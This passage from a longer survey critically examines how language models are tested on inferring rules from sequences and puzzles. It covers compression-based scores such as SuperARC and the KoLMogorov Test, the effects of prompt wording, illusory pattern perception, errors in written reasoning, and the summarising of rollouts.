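On list functions, GPT-4o's most common problem was finding a correct rule, and it was much better at turning one into code. Its 64 proposals included a correct rule in only 46.4% of trials, and condensing them to eight lost about a quarter of the correct ones. When a correct rule remained, the programs gave the right new list 95.9% of the time.

### Finding a rule and applying it

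Applying a correct rule was harder on ARC. GPT-4 proposed a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles, but it wrote a working program for only 33, even when people picked out the correct rules for it. Wang, Zelikman and their co-authors also gave it rules written by people. It solved 45% of the puzzles when it turned these rules into programs but only 19% when it applied them itself. A tester who saw only the 19% might conclude that GPT-4 couldn't infer the rules, even though it had been given them. Some of the rules may have been too vague, but that would have affected both scores.

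Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, object to tests that ask only for the next output because such tests mix inferring a rule with carrying it out. They asked models to write a Python function and counted it as correct only if it gave the right output on all ten new examples. They also replaced some of the examples shown to the models with wrong ones, and warned the models that some might be wrong. When 30% of the examples were wrong, GPT-4o's score on list functions fell from 39.9% to 26.1%.

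An average score can stay the same even when results change on many individual problems. DeepSeek-R1 had to work out a cipher that replaces each letter with the one in the opposite position in the alphabet (A with Z, B with Y). It solved 65 of 100 problems when all the examples were correct and 65 when 10% of them were wrong. But it failed 15 problems in the second condition that it had solved in the first, and solved 15 that it had failed. Li, Wang and their co-authors take this as a sign of unstable reasoning. However, results would probably also differ on some problems between two runs with correct examples, so part of the instability may be variation between sampled answers.

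Because the models wrote their rules as code, the researchers could also see what kind of mistake they made. In one task, the examples were additions in base 7, where 25 + 36 = 64. GPT-4o sometimes took the rule to be ordinary addition plus a constant. The ordinary sum here is 61, so adding 3 gives the right answer, as it does whenever only the units column carries. But in base 7, 45 + 36 is 114, and the constant rule gives 84, so one such example is enough to refute it. The model had failed to find the rule, and more careful arithmetic would not have corrected that.

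A program can also fail even when the model has grasped the pattern. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same artificial ARC puzzles. One learned to write programs and the other to give the output grid directly. They solved a similar number of the 400 test puzzles, but mostly different ones. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers trained many more copies from different random starting points. Two copies tended to solve the same puzzles only if they answered in the same way.

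The models that wrote programs did better on puzzles that needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, while the models that answered directly did better on looser visual patterns, which are hard to express in code. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model can't generalise from the examples, because it might have solved the same puzzle in the other format.

The two formats also work well together. Li, Hu and their co-authors used a program if one fitted all the shown examples, and the direct answer if none did. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave the wrong answer. With more training data and further training during the test, the combination solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 38.0% for programs alone and 60.2% for the average person. These results, published in 2025, are for small models and don't show the limit of what language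 models can do on ARC.

People, too, can sometimes follow a rule better than they can state it. But in the text game from the section on how many terms a rule needs, the two abilities were more closely correlated in people than in models. Zheng and colleagues asked players to state the rules and compared the quality of their statements with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation was 0.85 for people and 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. Both correlations could partly reflect task difficulty, since players would be better at both stating and using the rule on easier tasks. The lower correlation for models is also consistent with the copying that they suspected in one of their tasks.

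## Scoring a rule by how much it compresses

A program's length, like its accuracy on held-out terms, can help show whether it computes a sequence from a rule or just stores it. A rule can produce many terms from a few symbols, while a stored list gets longer with every term. Some testers therefore score a model by how much shorter its program is than the data.

### Why a short program is evidence of a rule

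There are far fewer short programs than long sequences, so a sequence with no regularity almost never has a short program. *The program is still there* gives an example from Rule 30, a row of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The middle cell's states look random, but a program of 74.5 bits produces the first 500 of them. There are at most about 2⁷⁵ programs that short, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰ binary strings of 500 digits. At most about one string in 2⁴²⁵ can therefore have such a program, so finding one is overwhelming evidence that the digits follow a rule.

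In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the researcher Hector Zenil describes the history of science in the same way. Astronomers first collected long lists of where the stars and planets were, then found much shorter models that explained the lists.

*The program is still there*, by Jorge Silva, accepts a program only if it is shorter than the shown terms and gets the held-out terms right. The search found such programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences. Some of the others failed because the program was no shorter than the shown terms. Such a program may still be correct, but there are too few terms to justify it.

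The tester also needs a measure of length that can detect rules. Ordinary file compressors mostly look for repetition. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the example of writing the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A very short program can print this sequence forever, but LZ78, a standard compression method, never compresses it much, however long it gets.

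### The KoLMogorov Test

*The KoLMogorov Test* asks a model for the shortest Python program that prints a given sequence of numbers from 0 to 255. Some sequences are 128-number pieces of real data (speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA). The researchers made others by joining, repeating and interleaving simpler sequences.

One example has 74 numbers, which take 592 bits to list. The first 22 are arbitrary. The rest increase by threes, then by ones, then by fives, and finally repeat seven of the earlier numbers. A program for all 74 takes 320 bits in the small language that the researchers designed for such sequences, and 181 of those bits store the arbitrary numbers. A tester who marks answers only as rule or copy would have trouble with this program, but under a score based on length it earns credit for the part that follows rules.

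The researchers report how often the program is correct. For correct programs, they also report the size of the program divided by the size of the sequence after compression with gzip, a common file compressor. They compress Python programs with gzip too. A ratio below 1 means the program is smaller than the compressed sequence.

| Model | 8-bit audio: correct | DNA: correct | Text: correct | Artificial: correct | Artificial: size ratio |
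|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.0% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

The first three are general-purpose models from 2024, and on average their correct programs were larger than the compressed data. This is partly because a Python program has to write each number as up to three digits and a comma, while the data stores it in one byte. Gzip removes only part of that difference.

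The researchers trained SeqCoder-8B, a Llama model, on a million artificial sequences paired with their programs. The model writes programs in the researchers' small language, and they measure these with a code made for that language, so its ratio isn't directly comparable with the others. It clearly learned the kinds of pattern their generator produces, but this barely helped with real data.

The scores on real data are weak evidence about induction. Nearly all the correct programs on that data just repeated the input, so a model's accuracy mainly measures how reliably it copies 128 numbers. Nobody knows the shortest program for a piece of speech that long, and it may not be much shorter than a copy. The researchers are right that the compression score can't produce false positives, because a program that is both short and correct captures a regularity. But a poor score may mean that the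 model missed a rule or that there was no rule to find.

Short sequences are easier to reproduce but leave little to compress, which is a serious problem for a test made of short strings. On audio sequences of 16 numbers, gzip saved about 3% of the space, compared with 38% at 128 numbers. Llama 3.1 405B was right more often on the shorter sequences (47.1% against 14.2%), but its correct programs were 3.2 times the size of the compressed data.

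### How SuperARC scores an answer

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, propose a test of artificial superintelligence based on compression. It appeared in the journal Nature Communications in June 2026, and Zenil led the work. In its main experiment, language models had to find a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary strings. The researchers sorted the correct answers into three classes, illustrated here with the string 010010010:

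| Class | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print | Print 010010010. | 1/100 |
| Ordinal | Put a 1 at positions 2, 5 and 8. | 1/10 |
| Neither | Write 010 three times. | 1 |

They regard an ordinal answer as a soft copy, because it lists where the 1s are without saying why. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of all answers that are correct and fall under neither, ordinal and print. Each δ measures how well the answers in that class compress their strings. For a single answer it is

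δ = tanh(C(string) / C(formula))

where C is an estimate of complexity and tanh is a function that keeps the result below 1. The researchers then take the harmonic mean over the class.

To estimate C, they use two methods that Zenil helped to develop. The coding theorem method runs a huge number of tiny programs and counts how often each short string comes out, treating frequent strings as simple. The block decomposition method cuts a longer string into blocks and adds up their values, with only a small charge for repeats:

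BDM(x) = Σ [ CTM(xᵢ) + log mᵢ ]

CTM(xᵢ) is the first method's value for block xᵢ, and mᵢ is the number of times that block occurs. The researchers then rescale the total so that 0 corresponds to the simplest possible object of the same size and 1 to the most complex.

ChatGPT-4.5 had the highest score of the 28 language models. All its answers were ordinal, so ρ₂ = 1 and the other shares are 0. With δ₂ = 0.419, its score is 0.419/10 = 0.042. These are some of the other results:

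| Model | Neither | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini (version not given) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

### What the researchers conclude

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are competent at replicating patterns but "lack critical elements" of general intelligence and superintelligence. They see the many print answers as a sign that the models don't understand the sequences. They also report that newer versions often do worse than older ones, and conclude that further progress "can only be achieved in combination with symbolic approaches", which use explicit rules and programs.

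All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so even the accurate low scores may not hold for current models. In the Nautilus interview, Zenil mentions AI systems that had recently solved 50-year-old mathematical problems. He says these are no longer pure language models because they work with symbolic systems. But ChatGPT-5.2 and other models in the table may also be hybrids, and if they are, their scores of zero are evidence against the combination he recommends too.

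Strangely, fifteen of the 28 models got all 100 strings wrong, although printing the string would have counted as correct and several older models did that every time. ChatGPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string, so it more likely tried to find a formula and failed, or gave answers that the checking procedure couldn't evaluate. It is hard to tell because the main article doesn't show any of these answers.

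This also weakens the claim that models are getting worse. An earlier DeepSeek model printed every string and scored 0.007, while the later DeepSeek-R1 got every string wrong and scored 0. If R1 was attempting real formulas, its lower score partly reflects attempting a harder kind of answer. OpenAI's models don't show a steady decline either. ChatGPT-4o scored 0, the later ChatGPT-4.5 ranked first, and ChatGPT-5 scored 0 again.

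### What the score rewards

Compression has little influence on the ranking. Gemini's print answers have δ₃ = 0.762, which is tanh(1), the value for a formula as complex as its string. No class of answers from any language model had a higher δ. ChatGPT-4.5's value of 0.419 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.45, so its formulas were on average more than twice as complex, by this measure, as the strings they described. Without the weights, these values would be the scores, and Gemini would rank above ChatGPT-4.5. ChatGPT-4.5 comes first because the researchers chose to count an ordinal answer ten times as much as a print answer.

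Claude 3.5 gave six answers that were neither prints nor ordinals, and even these had an average δ of only 0.449. The researchers say that a formula with a higher relative complexity than its string suggests a failure to compress. By that standard, these six answers also failed, but they account for about 0.027 of Claude 3.5's score of 0.033.

Rescaling C causes another problem. It was meant to make objects of different sizes comparable, but compression is itself a difference in size. Adding a long row of zeros to a formula as a comment would make the formula longer and lower its relative complexity, so its δ would rise.

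The top row of the results lists the researchers' own two methods together with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer can run, with a score of exactly 1. The article says the methods "would achieve perfect scores" and excel "by design", so the score seems to be assumed rather than measured. It can't show that any working system does better than the language models.

A separate experiment did compare the two methods with other systems, but it is similarly circular. Three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary strings. On "climbers", strings with unusually low complexity for their length, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, and the other two were right about half the time. The block decomposition method was the gold standard and also determined which strings counted as climbers, so the test used strings that this method already rated as simple.

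### When printing is the shortest program

When the goal is to find the shortest program, a program that just prints the sequence can be the correct answer. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) states that, in general, a program for a string of high complexity essentially contains the string. For very short strings, readers can check this by counting characters.

The Python program `print(101100)` outputs the string 101100 and has 13 characters. A shorter program of this form would need an expression of at most five characters between the brackets. The largest five-digit number is 99999, and the largest product that fits is 99*99, or 9,801. Some powers and repeated doublings that fit are larger, but none of them equals 101100. So `print(101100)` is the shortest program of this form that outputs the string.

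The next table compares three ways of printing a string that starts with 1. The second works only for the alternating string 1010…, as in `print("10"*3)`. The third stores the string as a decimal number and converts it to binary, as in `print(f"{44:b}")`, which prints 101100.

| Digits in the string | Print it | Repeat "10" | Convert a decimal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 | 15 | 13 | 17 |
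| 12 | 19 | 13 | 18 |
| 24 | 31 | 14 | 21 or 22 |

Even for the alternating string, stating the rule saves nothing at six digits. An irregular string can only be printed or converted, and printing is at least as short up to 11 digits. From 12 digits on, the conversion is shorter, so a tester who counted characters would reward it, even though it contains no rule and just stores the digits in a more compact notation.

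Under SuperARC's formula, a model that answered `print(101100)` for a string like 101100 would score less than 0.01 out of 1, even though there may be no better answer. The main article describes its strings as short but doesn't give their lengths, so it is unclear how many of the 100 this affects.

Hernández-Orallo proves a related result for his own test. If an item is unquestionable, its rule must take fewer bits than a listing of the terms, by at least the test's tolerance. Otherwise, a listing with a different ending would be just as good an explanation, because a listing can end in any digit and take almost the same number of bits. A string whose shortest program is a copy therefore has no single defensible continuation, and a model makes no mistake by not giving a rule for it.

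### The integer sequences

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tried 90 sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The models did better on these. They scored higher and gave more ordinal answers, as well as more answers that were neither ordinal nor print. The researchers attribute the improvement to memory, since formulas for well-known integer sequences are common in training data, so they based the published ranking on binary strings alone.

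Memory may explain why the models do better on integer sequences, and Ganeshan's results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that it can matter. But the models would also do better on these sequences if they were inferring rules, because larger numbers carry more evidence. A binary string of 12 digits holds only 12 bits, too few to justify a rule that takes 20 bits to state. The first seven Fibonacci numbers, by contrast, already take more bits to list than their recurrence takes to state. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by writing new integer sequences with rules that no database contains. Instead, they removed all the integer sequences, the items on which a model had the best chance of showing that it could find a rule.

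### Hernández-Orallo's criticism and the defence

Hernández-Orallo makes several of these objections. He says SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, allows rival continuations, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. He is not surprised that models mostly answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence" in such a narrow setting. He wrote a competing test, but readers can check the objections without relying on his judgement.

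The problem of rival continuations applies most directly to the experiments where a model had to predict digits. In the formula experiment, any formula that reproduces the string counts as correct, so a model doesn't lose marks for choosing an unexpected rule. But the researchers check the formula only against digits the model has already seen. They say the score measures prediction as well as compression, but without held-out digits, it can't show whether a formula would predict new ones.

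Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity estimates depend on block size and can miss patterns that cross block boundaries. They argue that the models fail mainly on short sequences, where the estimates are most accurate, and that their conclusions rest on broad patterns rather than fine differences. But they also say that such estimates are less reliable for short sequences, and give this as their reason for rescaling them. Both statements could be true if the method ranks short strings well but gives poor absolute values. Two of the researchers, Ozelim and Zenil, have since built a test with an exactly computed reference. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes SuperARC as relying on "approximate complexity estimates".

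The defence is stronger when it appeals to broad patterns. Several models printed every string, and that would still be true with better estimates of complexity. But better estimates wouldn't show that those strings had shorter descriptions for the models to find.

To defend the metric statistically, the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular items in a test. They drew 25, 50, 75 or 100 strings at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores, repeating this 100 times for each sample size. The average scores were stable and varied less as the samples grew, which they take as evidence that the metric is robust.

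The bootstrap can show that a score doesn't depend on a few unusual strings, but not that the weights are fair or that printing was a mistake, because every sample uses the same weights, the same answers and strings from the same collection. Twenty-two of the 28 models gave the same class of answer to all 100 strings, so resampling couldn't change their shares, and the fifteen with no correct answers score 0 in every sample.

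Claude 3.5 is one of the few models for which the choice of strings matters. Most of its score comes from six answers, and about a fifth of random samples of 25 strings would include none of them. Even with 100 strings, the usual approximation gives its score a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.05. That range includes the scores of all three models ranked above it, so the order of the top four is largely uncertain.

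The researchers also defend their plain prompts, arguing that extra information could bias the answers. In a related experiment, they had ChatGPT write programs in seven programming languages, and most of the correct ones just printed the sequence. But in the prompt they quote, they ask only for code "to produce the sequence" and don't mention length, so a program that prints the sequence meets the request.

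## How the prompt changes the score

Whether to ask for a short program is one of many choices that a tester makes when writing a prompt. Testers often don't report these choices, and each can move a score by its own route:

| Choice in the prompt | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Say that there is a rule | The model may offer one even if it has found none |
| Name the family of rules | The model has fewer rival rules to consider |
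| Include solved examples | They show the answer format, but also what kind of rule to expect |
| Change separators or number format | The model reads different tokens, and "1,024" can look like two terms |
| Leave room for written reasoning | The model can test its ideas, but also build on an early mistake |
| Give access to code | The arithmetic becomes exact if the model decides to run code |
| Allow the answer "no rule" | The model needn't guess, but may give up on a hard item |

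Naming the family of rules in the prompt or allowing "no rule" as an answer changes the task, but changing the separator between the numbers does not, so any effect the separator has on the score is noise.

### Asking for a regularity

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a prompt assumes that a series follows a rule. The title uses Francis Bacon's term for the human tendency to see more order in the world than there is. The researchers gave five models 724 series of five whole numbers and asked them to state "the regularity" in one sentence. A second version of the prompt also allowed the model to answer that the series was random. OpenAI's o3 judged the explanations. "Random" also counted as a success for all but the three perfectly regular types of series.

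| Type of series | Number | Example | Mean success | With "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 81 | 3, −6, 12, −24, 48 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Steadily growing differences | 100 | 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic, one term off by 1 | 81 | 8, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 41.7% | 53.8% |
| Geometric, one term off by 1 | 81 | 3, −6, 11, −24, 48 | 34.1% | 44.7% |
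| Growing differences, one term off by 1 | 100 | 4, 8, 11, 16, 22 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Random but increasing | 100 | 17, 25, 33, 43, 50 | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 100 | 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 | 26.8% | 78.0% |

The extra sentence had very different effects on the five models. These are the numbers of wrong explanations they gave for the 100 series in the last row:

| Model | Original prompt | With "random" allowed |
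|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 69 | 70 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 3 |
| o3 | 48 | 6 |

A tester who used only the first prompt would conclude that Llama 3.3 can't recognise a random series, but one who used only the second would conclude that it usually can.

A randomly generated series can fit a rule by chance. In 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 correctly found two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24, and the researchers counted this as a success. They counted an explanation as wrong if it contradicted the shown terms. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 answered that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. That rule turns 54 into 74, but it turns 74 into 18 instead of 24. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on which rule anyone considers simplest, which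 makes it stronger than most results on ambiguous items.

The exact success rates are less reliable. The researchers labelled some explanations by hand to choose a judge, and accepted one that said the amounts added in 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 come from "a repeating four-step cycle". Five numbers have only four gaps, so this is true of every series in the study. They also told the judge how they had generated each series, which may have made it more likely to reject rules for the random ones. As the judge, o3 accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers on random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 offers patterns it can recognise as wrong, but it had more information as a judge than when answering.

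When "random" was allowed as an answer, o4-mini's success rate on series with growing differences and one wrong term rose from 64% to 86%, but the share of answers that described the series correctly fell from 64% to 27%. The remaining successes, 59% of all answers, called the series random. On perfectly regular series, allowing "random" did almost no harm.

Newer models also infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, described events that might or might not be connected and asked for a rating from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. The average rating was 4.34 for people, 5.54 for GPT-5 and 6.24 for GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models' average fell but stayed 11% above the human average.

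Another of their tests is less convincing. Models had to pick a teammate from one of two communities, one with 18 good deeds in 26 reports and the other with 9 in 13. They usually picked the larger community, which the researchers treat as an illusion because the proportions are equal. But a cautious estimate that adds one good and one bad report to each community gives 19/28 for the larger and 10/15 for the smaller, which makes the larger very slightly better. The researchers also discarded answers in which the model didn't choose.

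### Listing the possible rules

If a computer program produces 2, 16 and 4, most people suspect powers of two, although even numbers fit too. A program that picked even numbers at random would rarely pick only powers of two, so the broader rule would make these examples a suspicious coincidence. If a program draws n numbers at random from a concept h with |h| members, any particular draw X has the probability

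p(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

There are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two from 1 to 100. One example that fits both concepts therefore favours powers of two by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, and three such examples favour them by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle.

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models follow it. They showed each model one to four numbers and asked whether the program would also produce another number. They had people's answers to the same questions for comparison. The plain prompt contained only the numbers and the question. A second prompt added two solved examples whose answers gave a reason, such as divisibility by 3. A third listed the properties of every number involved, for example that 96 is even and divisible by 8.

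With the plain prompt, the models' answers were mostly no better than random answers at matching the narrowest concept that fit the examples, and giving more examples hardly helped. Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. When the prompt listed the properties, GPT-4o's answers became very similar to people's. Solved examples had a similar effect on GPT-4o but helped the smaller models less consistently. GPT-4o was right about nearly all the properties when asked about them directly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its poor result with the plain prompt.

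Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can become sensitive to suspicious coincidences once they have access to the possible rules. However, a model could get similar results by comparing lists, accepting a new number only if it has every listed property that the shown numbers share. After 2, 16 and 4, the shared properties are being even and being a power of two, so the model would accept 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. That is almost exactly the narrow concept, reached without accounting for how unlikely the examples were. After 64 alone, the model would accept only 64, because no other number up to 100 has all the same properties. Its answers would therefore match the narrowest concept more closely as it saw more examples, which is the pattern the researchers were looking for.

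### When written reasoning hurts

Writing out its reasoning should help a model catch rules that contradict the examples. In the *Idola Tribus* study, the three models that reason before answering did better than the other two on random and nearly regular series. But Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found the opposite when models had to work out hidden rules in chess, poker, dice and blackjack from records of play. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as five consecutive primes beating three of a kind in poker.

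The researchers compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models from the same developers. Most models inferred over 90% of the standard rules, but the reasoning models did consistently worse on the invented ones. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, compared with less than 25% for o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Jin and his co-authors explain this with a model of how errors build up. Let e be the gap between the model's current belief and the right answer. After step k it is

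eₖ = (1 − γαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

Here α measures how well the model's current sub-question targets the problem, ε is the error in its answer to that question, and γ is how far it shifts its belief in response. This gives three ways to fail:

- In a breakdown error, the model asks itself the wrong question. If α is zero it learns nothing useful, and if α is negative it moves away from the answer.
- In a solving error, the question is useful but the model answers it wrongly.
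- In a summary error, the model stops too early or carries on too long.

They also present a proof that the expected squared error falls up to an ideal number of steps and then rises. This doesn't follow from the equation if γ is fixed and α and ε are drawn independently from the same distributions at every step. In that case E(N) = rE(N−1) + c, where E is the expected squared error and r and c are constants, so the error can only keep falling, keep rising or stay level. For it to fall and then rise, something must change between steps, such as the model asking worse questions later on.

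Across the four games and three reasoning models, solving errors made up 79% to 95% of failures, breakdown errors 3% to 14% and summary errors 1% to 8%. The most common solving error was doing arithmetic on things like card suits and board positions. Arithmetic is usually the right approach to a number sequence, so this weakness may matter much less there.

The comparison between models has problems too. Three of the four reasoning models were small versions, while the models they were compared with were large flagships. The fourth, o3, was not a small version, so its low score on the chess rule is harder to explain by size. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged the answers. In one answer that the paper presents as a success, GPT-4o wrote only that a pattern "likely based on prime numbers" beats three of a kind, which is much vaguer than the true rule.

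Changing the prompt removed much of the reasoning models' deficit. Jin and colleagues gave these models a fixed sequence of steps, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the reasoning models overtook the other models in most games. The worked examples may have hinted at what kind of rule to look for, so part of this gain may not come from better reasoning.

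Nobody appears to have counted the three kinds of error in newer models, and the nearest later evidence is mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off on character-level text tasks. Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it had one solved example, and reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B on the four easiest tasks. In the rock-paper-scissors test described earlier, DeepSeek's reasoning version did much better than its chat version. Written reasoning can still hurt performance, but these results don't support the claim that it generally harms induction.

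### Separators, answer formats and code

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates solved examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, moved by up to 23% in either direction, and the choice of character could put any of the models they compared in first place. Models became more robust when the prompt named the separator. Number-sequence tests also need a separator between terms, though the size of its effect may differ.

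Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates. On one science test, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with a rigid scoring method, but only 0.005 when a language model judged the answers. On mathematics problems, a carefully written scoring program ranked the models about as consistently as the judge did. Such a program should also work for number sequences, because it can easily recognise an answer such as 31 in several formats.

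Average scores can be stable even when answers to individual questions are not. Human annotators checked some of the same responses and found that the 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions. A language model used as a judge can also be sensitive to its own prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's prompt changed models' positions in 43.3% of comparisons on a question-answering task and in none on a dialogue task. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that such reversals occur mostly between models with similar scores.

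The changed-arithmetic experiment from the section on how many terms a rule needs shows how a prompt can affect a score without affecting induction. O'Brien and colleagues used four instructions, two that asked for written steps and two that asked for only the answer. With 64 examples, the standard deviation across instructions was 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 14.3 for Llama 3 8B. But Llama's was already 9.0 with no examples, when it had no evidence from which to infer a rule, so much of its sensitivity to the instructions probably comes from arithmetic or answer format.

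Access to code can also make scores vary. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked models to count the atoms in a molecule and offered them a tool that does so. Qwen3-8B used the tool and answered correctly under four wordings of one question, but under a fifth it counted without it and got the answer wrong. On mathematics problems, four of the six models were less accurate with a calculator and an equation solver than with reasoning alone. A tester who offers code should therefore report how often each model used it.

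### Reporting the spread

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the prompt as a random sample from all prompts with the same meaning. The tester runs a cheap reference model on many of them, say 100, and finds how many are needed for the mean and variance to come within 0.01 of their values for the full set, with 90% confidence. The tester then runs every model on that many prompts and reports the median and the range of the middle half of the scores. For the mean alone, the number of prompts needed is roughly (1.645s/0.01)², where s is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. This gives 11 prompts if s is 0.02 and 68 if s is 0.05.

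Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three question-answering benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped, leaving no clear winner.

Suppose two models take a sequence test under five equivalent wordings, with these invented scores:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the sequence. | 62% | 60% | +2 |
| Give the next number. | 58% | 63% | −5 |
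| What number comes next? | 70% | 59% | +11 |
| Write the following term. | 55% | 61% | −6 |
| Which number follows? | 65% | 62% | +3 |
| Mean | 62% | 61% | +1 |

A tester who used only the third wording would report that A leads by 11 points, and one who used only the fourth would report that B leads by 6. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the range of these differences the pair's wording spread, which here is 11 − (−6) = 17 points. The mean difference is 1 point with a standard error of about 3, so the test doesn't show which model is better. The results do suggest that B is less sensitive to wording, which the means alone would not show.

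Averaging scores across prompts works only when the prompts set the same task. Llama 3.3's average success rate on random series across the two *Idola Tribus* prompts would be 43%, which does not reflect how the model behaves under either prompt.

### Which prompt is fair

The next term of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is 31 if the prompt specifies the lowest-degree polynomial that fits, and 32 if it specifies that each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Either prompt makes the item well posed, but the solver then only has to fit a few numbers to a known formula. Without such a hint, the solver also has to guess which rule the tester has in mind, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily help. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models given ill-posed questions often notice the problem early, then speculate at length about what the user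 wants.

*A2RBench* (2026) requires models to state their rule and favors the simplest one that fits the examples. This helps identify some right answers that came from a contrived rule, but the tester still has to decide what counts as simplest.

To compare how well models infer rules, it is probably fairer for the prompt to name a broad family, such as recurrences with small whole-number coefficients, and to allow "no rule in this family" as an answer. The test should include some sequences where that answer is correct and count it as an error on the rest. Otherwise, a model could raise its score by giving up, as o4-mini did on the nearly regular series.

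A scientist with new data has nobody to say which family the rule belongs to, so a score without the hint is a better guide to that kind of use. Running both versions takes little extra effort and shows how much the hint helps. A large gain, like GPT-5's on one of the tasks with three-state machines, suggests that the model can find the rule once it considers the right family.

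## What is lost when many rollouts are averaged

A model sampled at a temperature above zero can answer the same prompt with 31 in one rollout and 60 in the next. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always prevent this. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, explain that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that this order can change with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

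Testers often sample several rollouts per item but usually publish one number per model, and models that behave very differently can get the same number.

### Four ways to summarise the rollouts

Suppose a tester samples n rollouts for an item and c of them are correct. Four summaries are common, each averaged over all the items:

- avg@n is the share of correct rollouts, c/n. It estimates the chance that a single rollout is correct.
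- Majority vote marks only the most common of the n answers. When the rollouts include written reasoning, researchers often call this self-consistency.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct.
- pass^k is the chance that all k rollouts are correct.

A tester could estimate pass@k by sampling k rollouts and looking for a success, but the result would be noisy. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, use the standard estimator, which needs n to be at least k:

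pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

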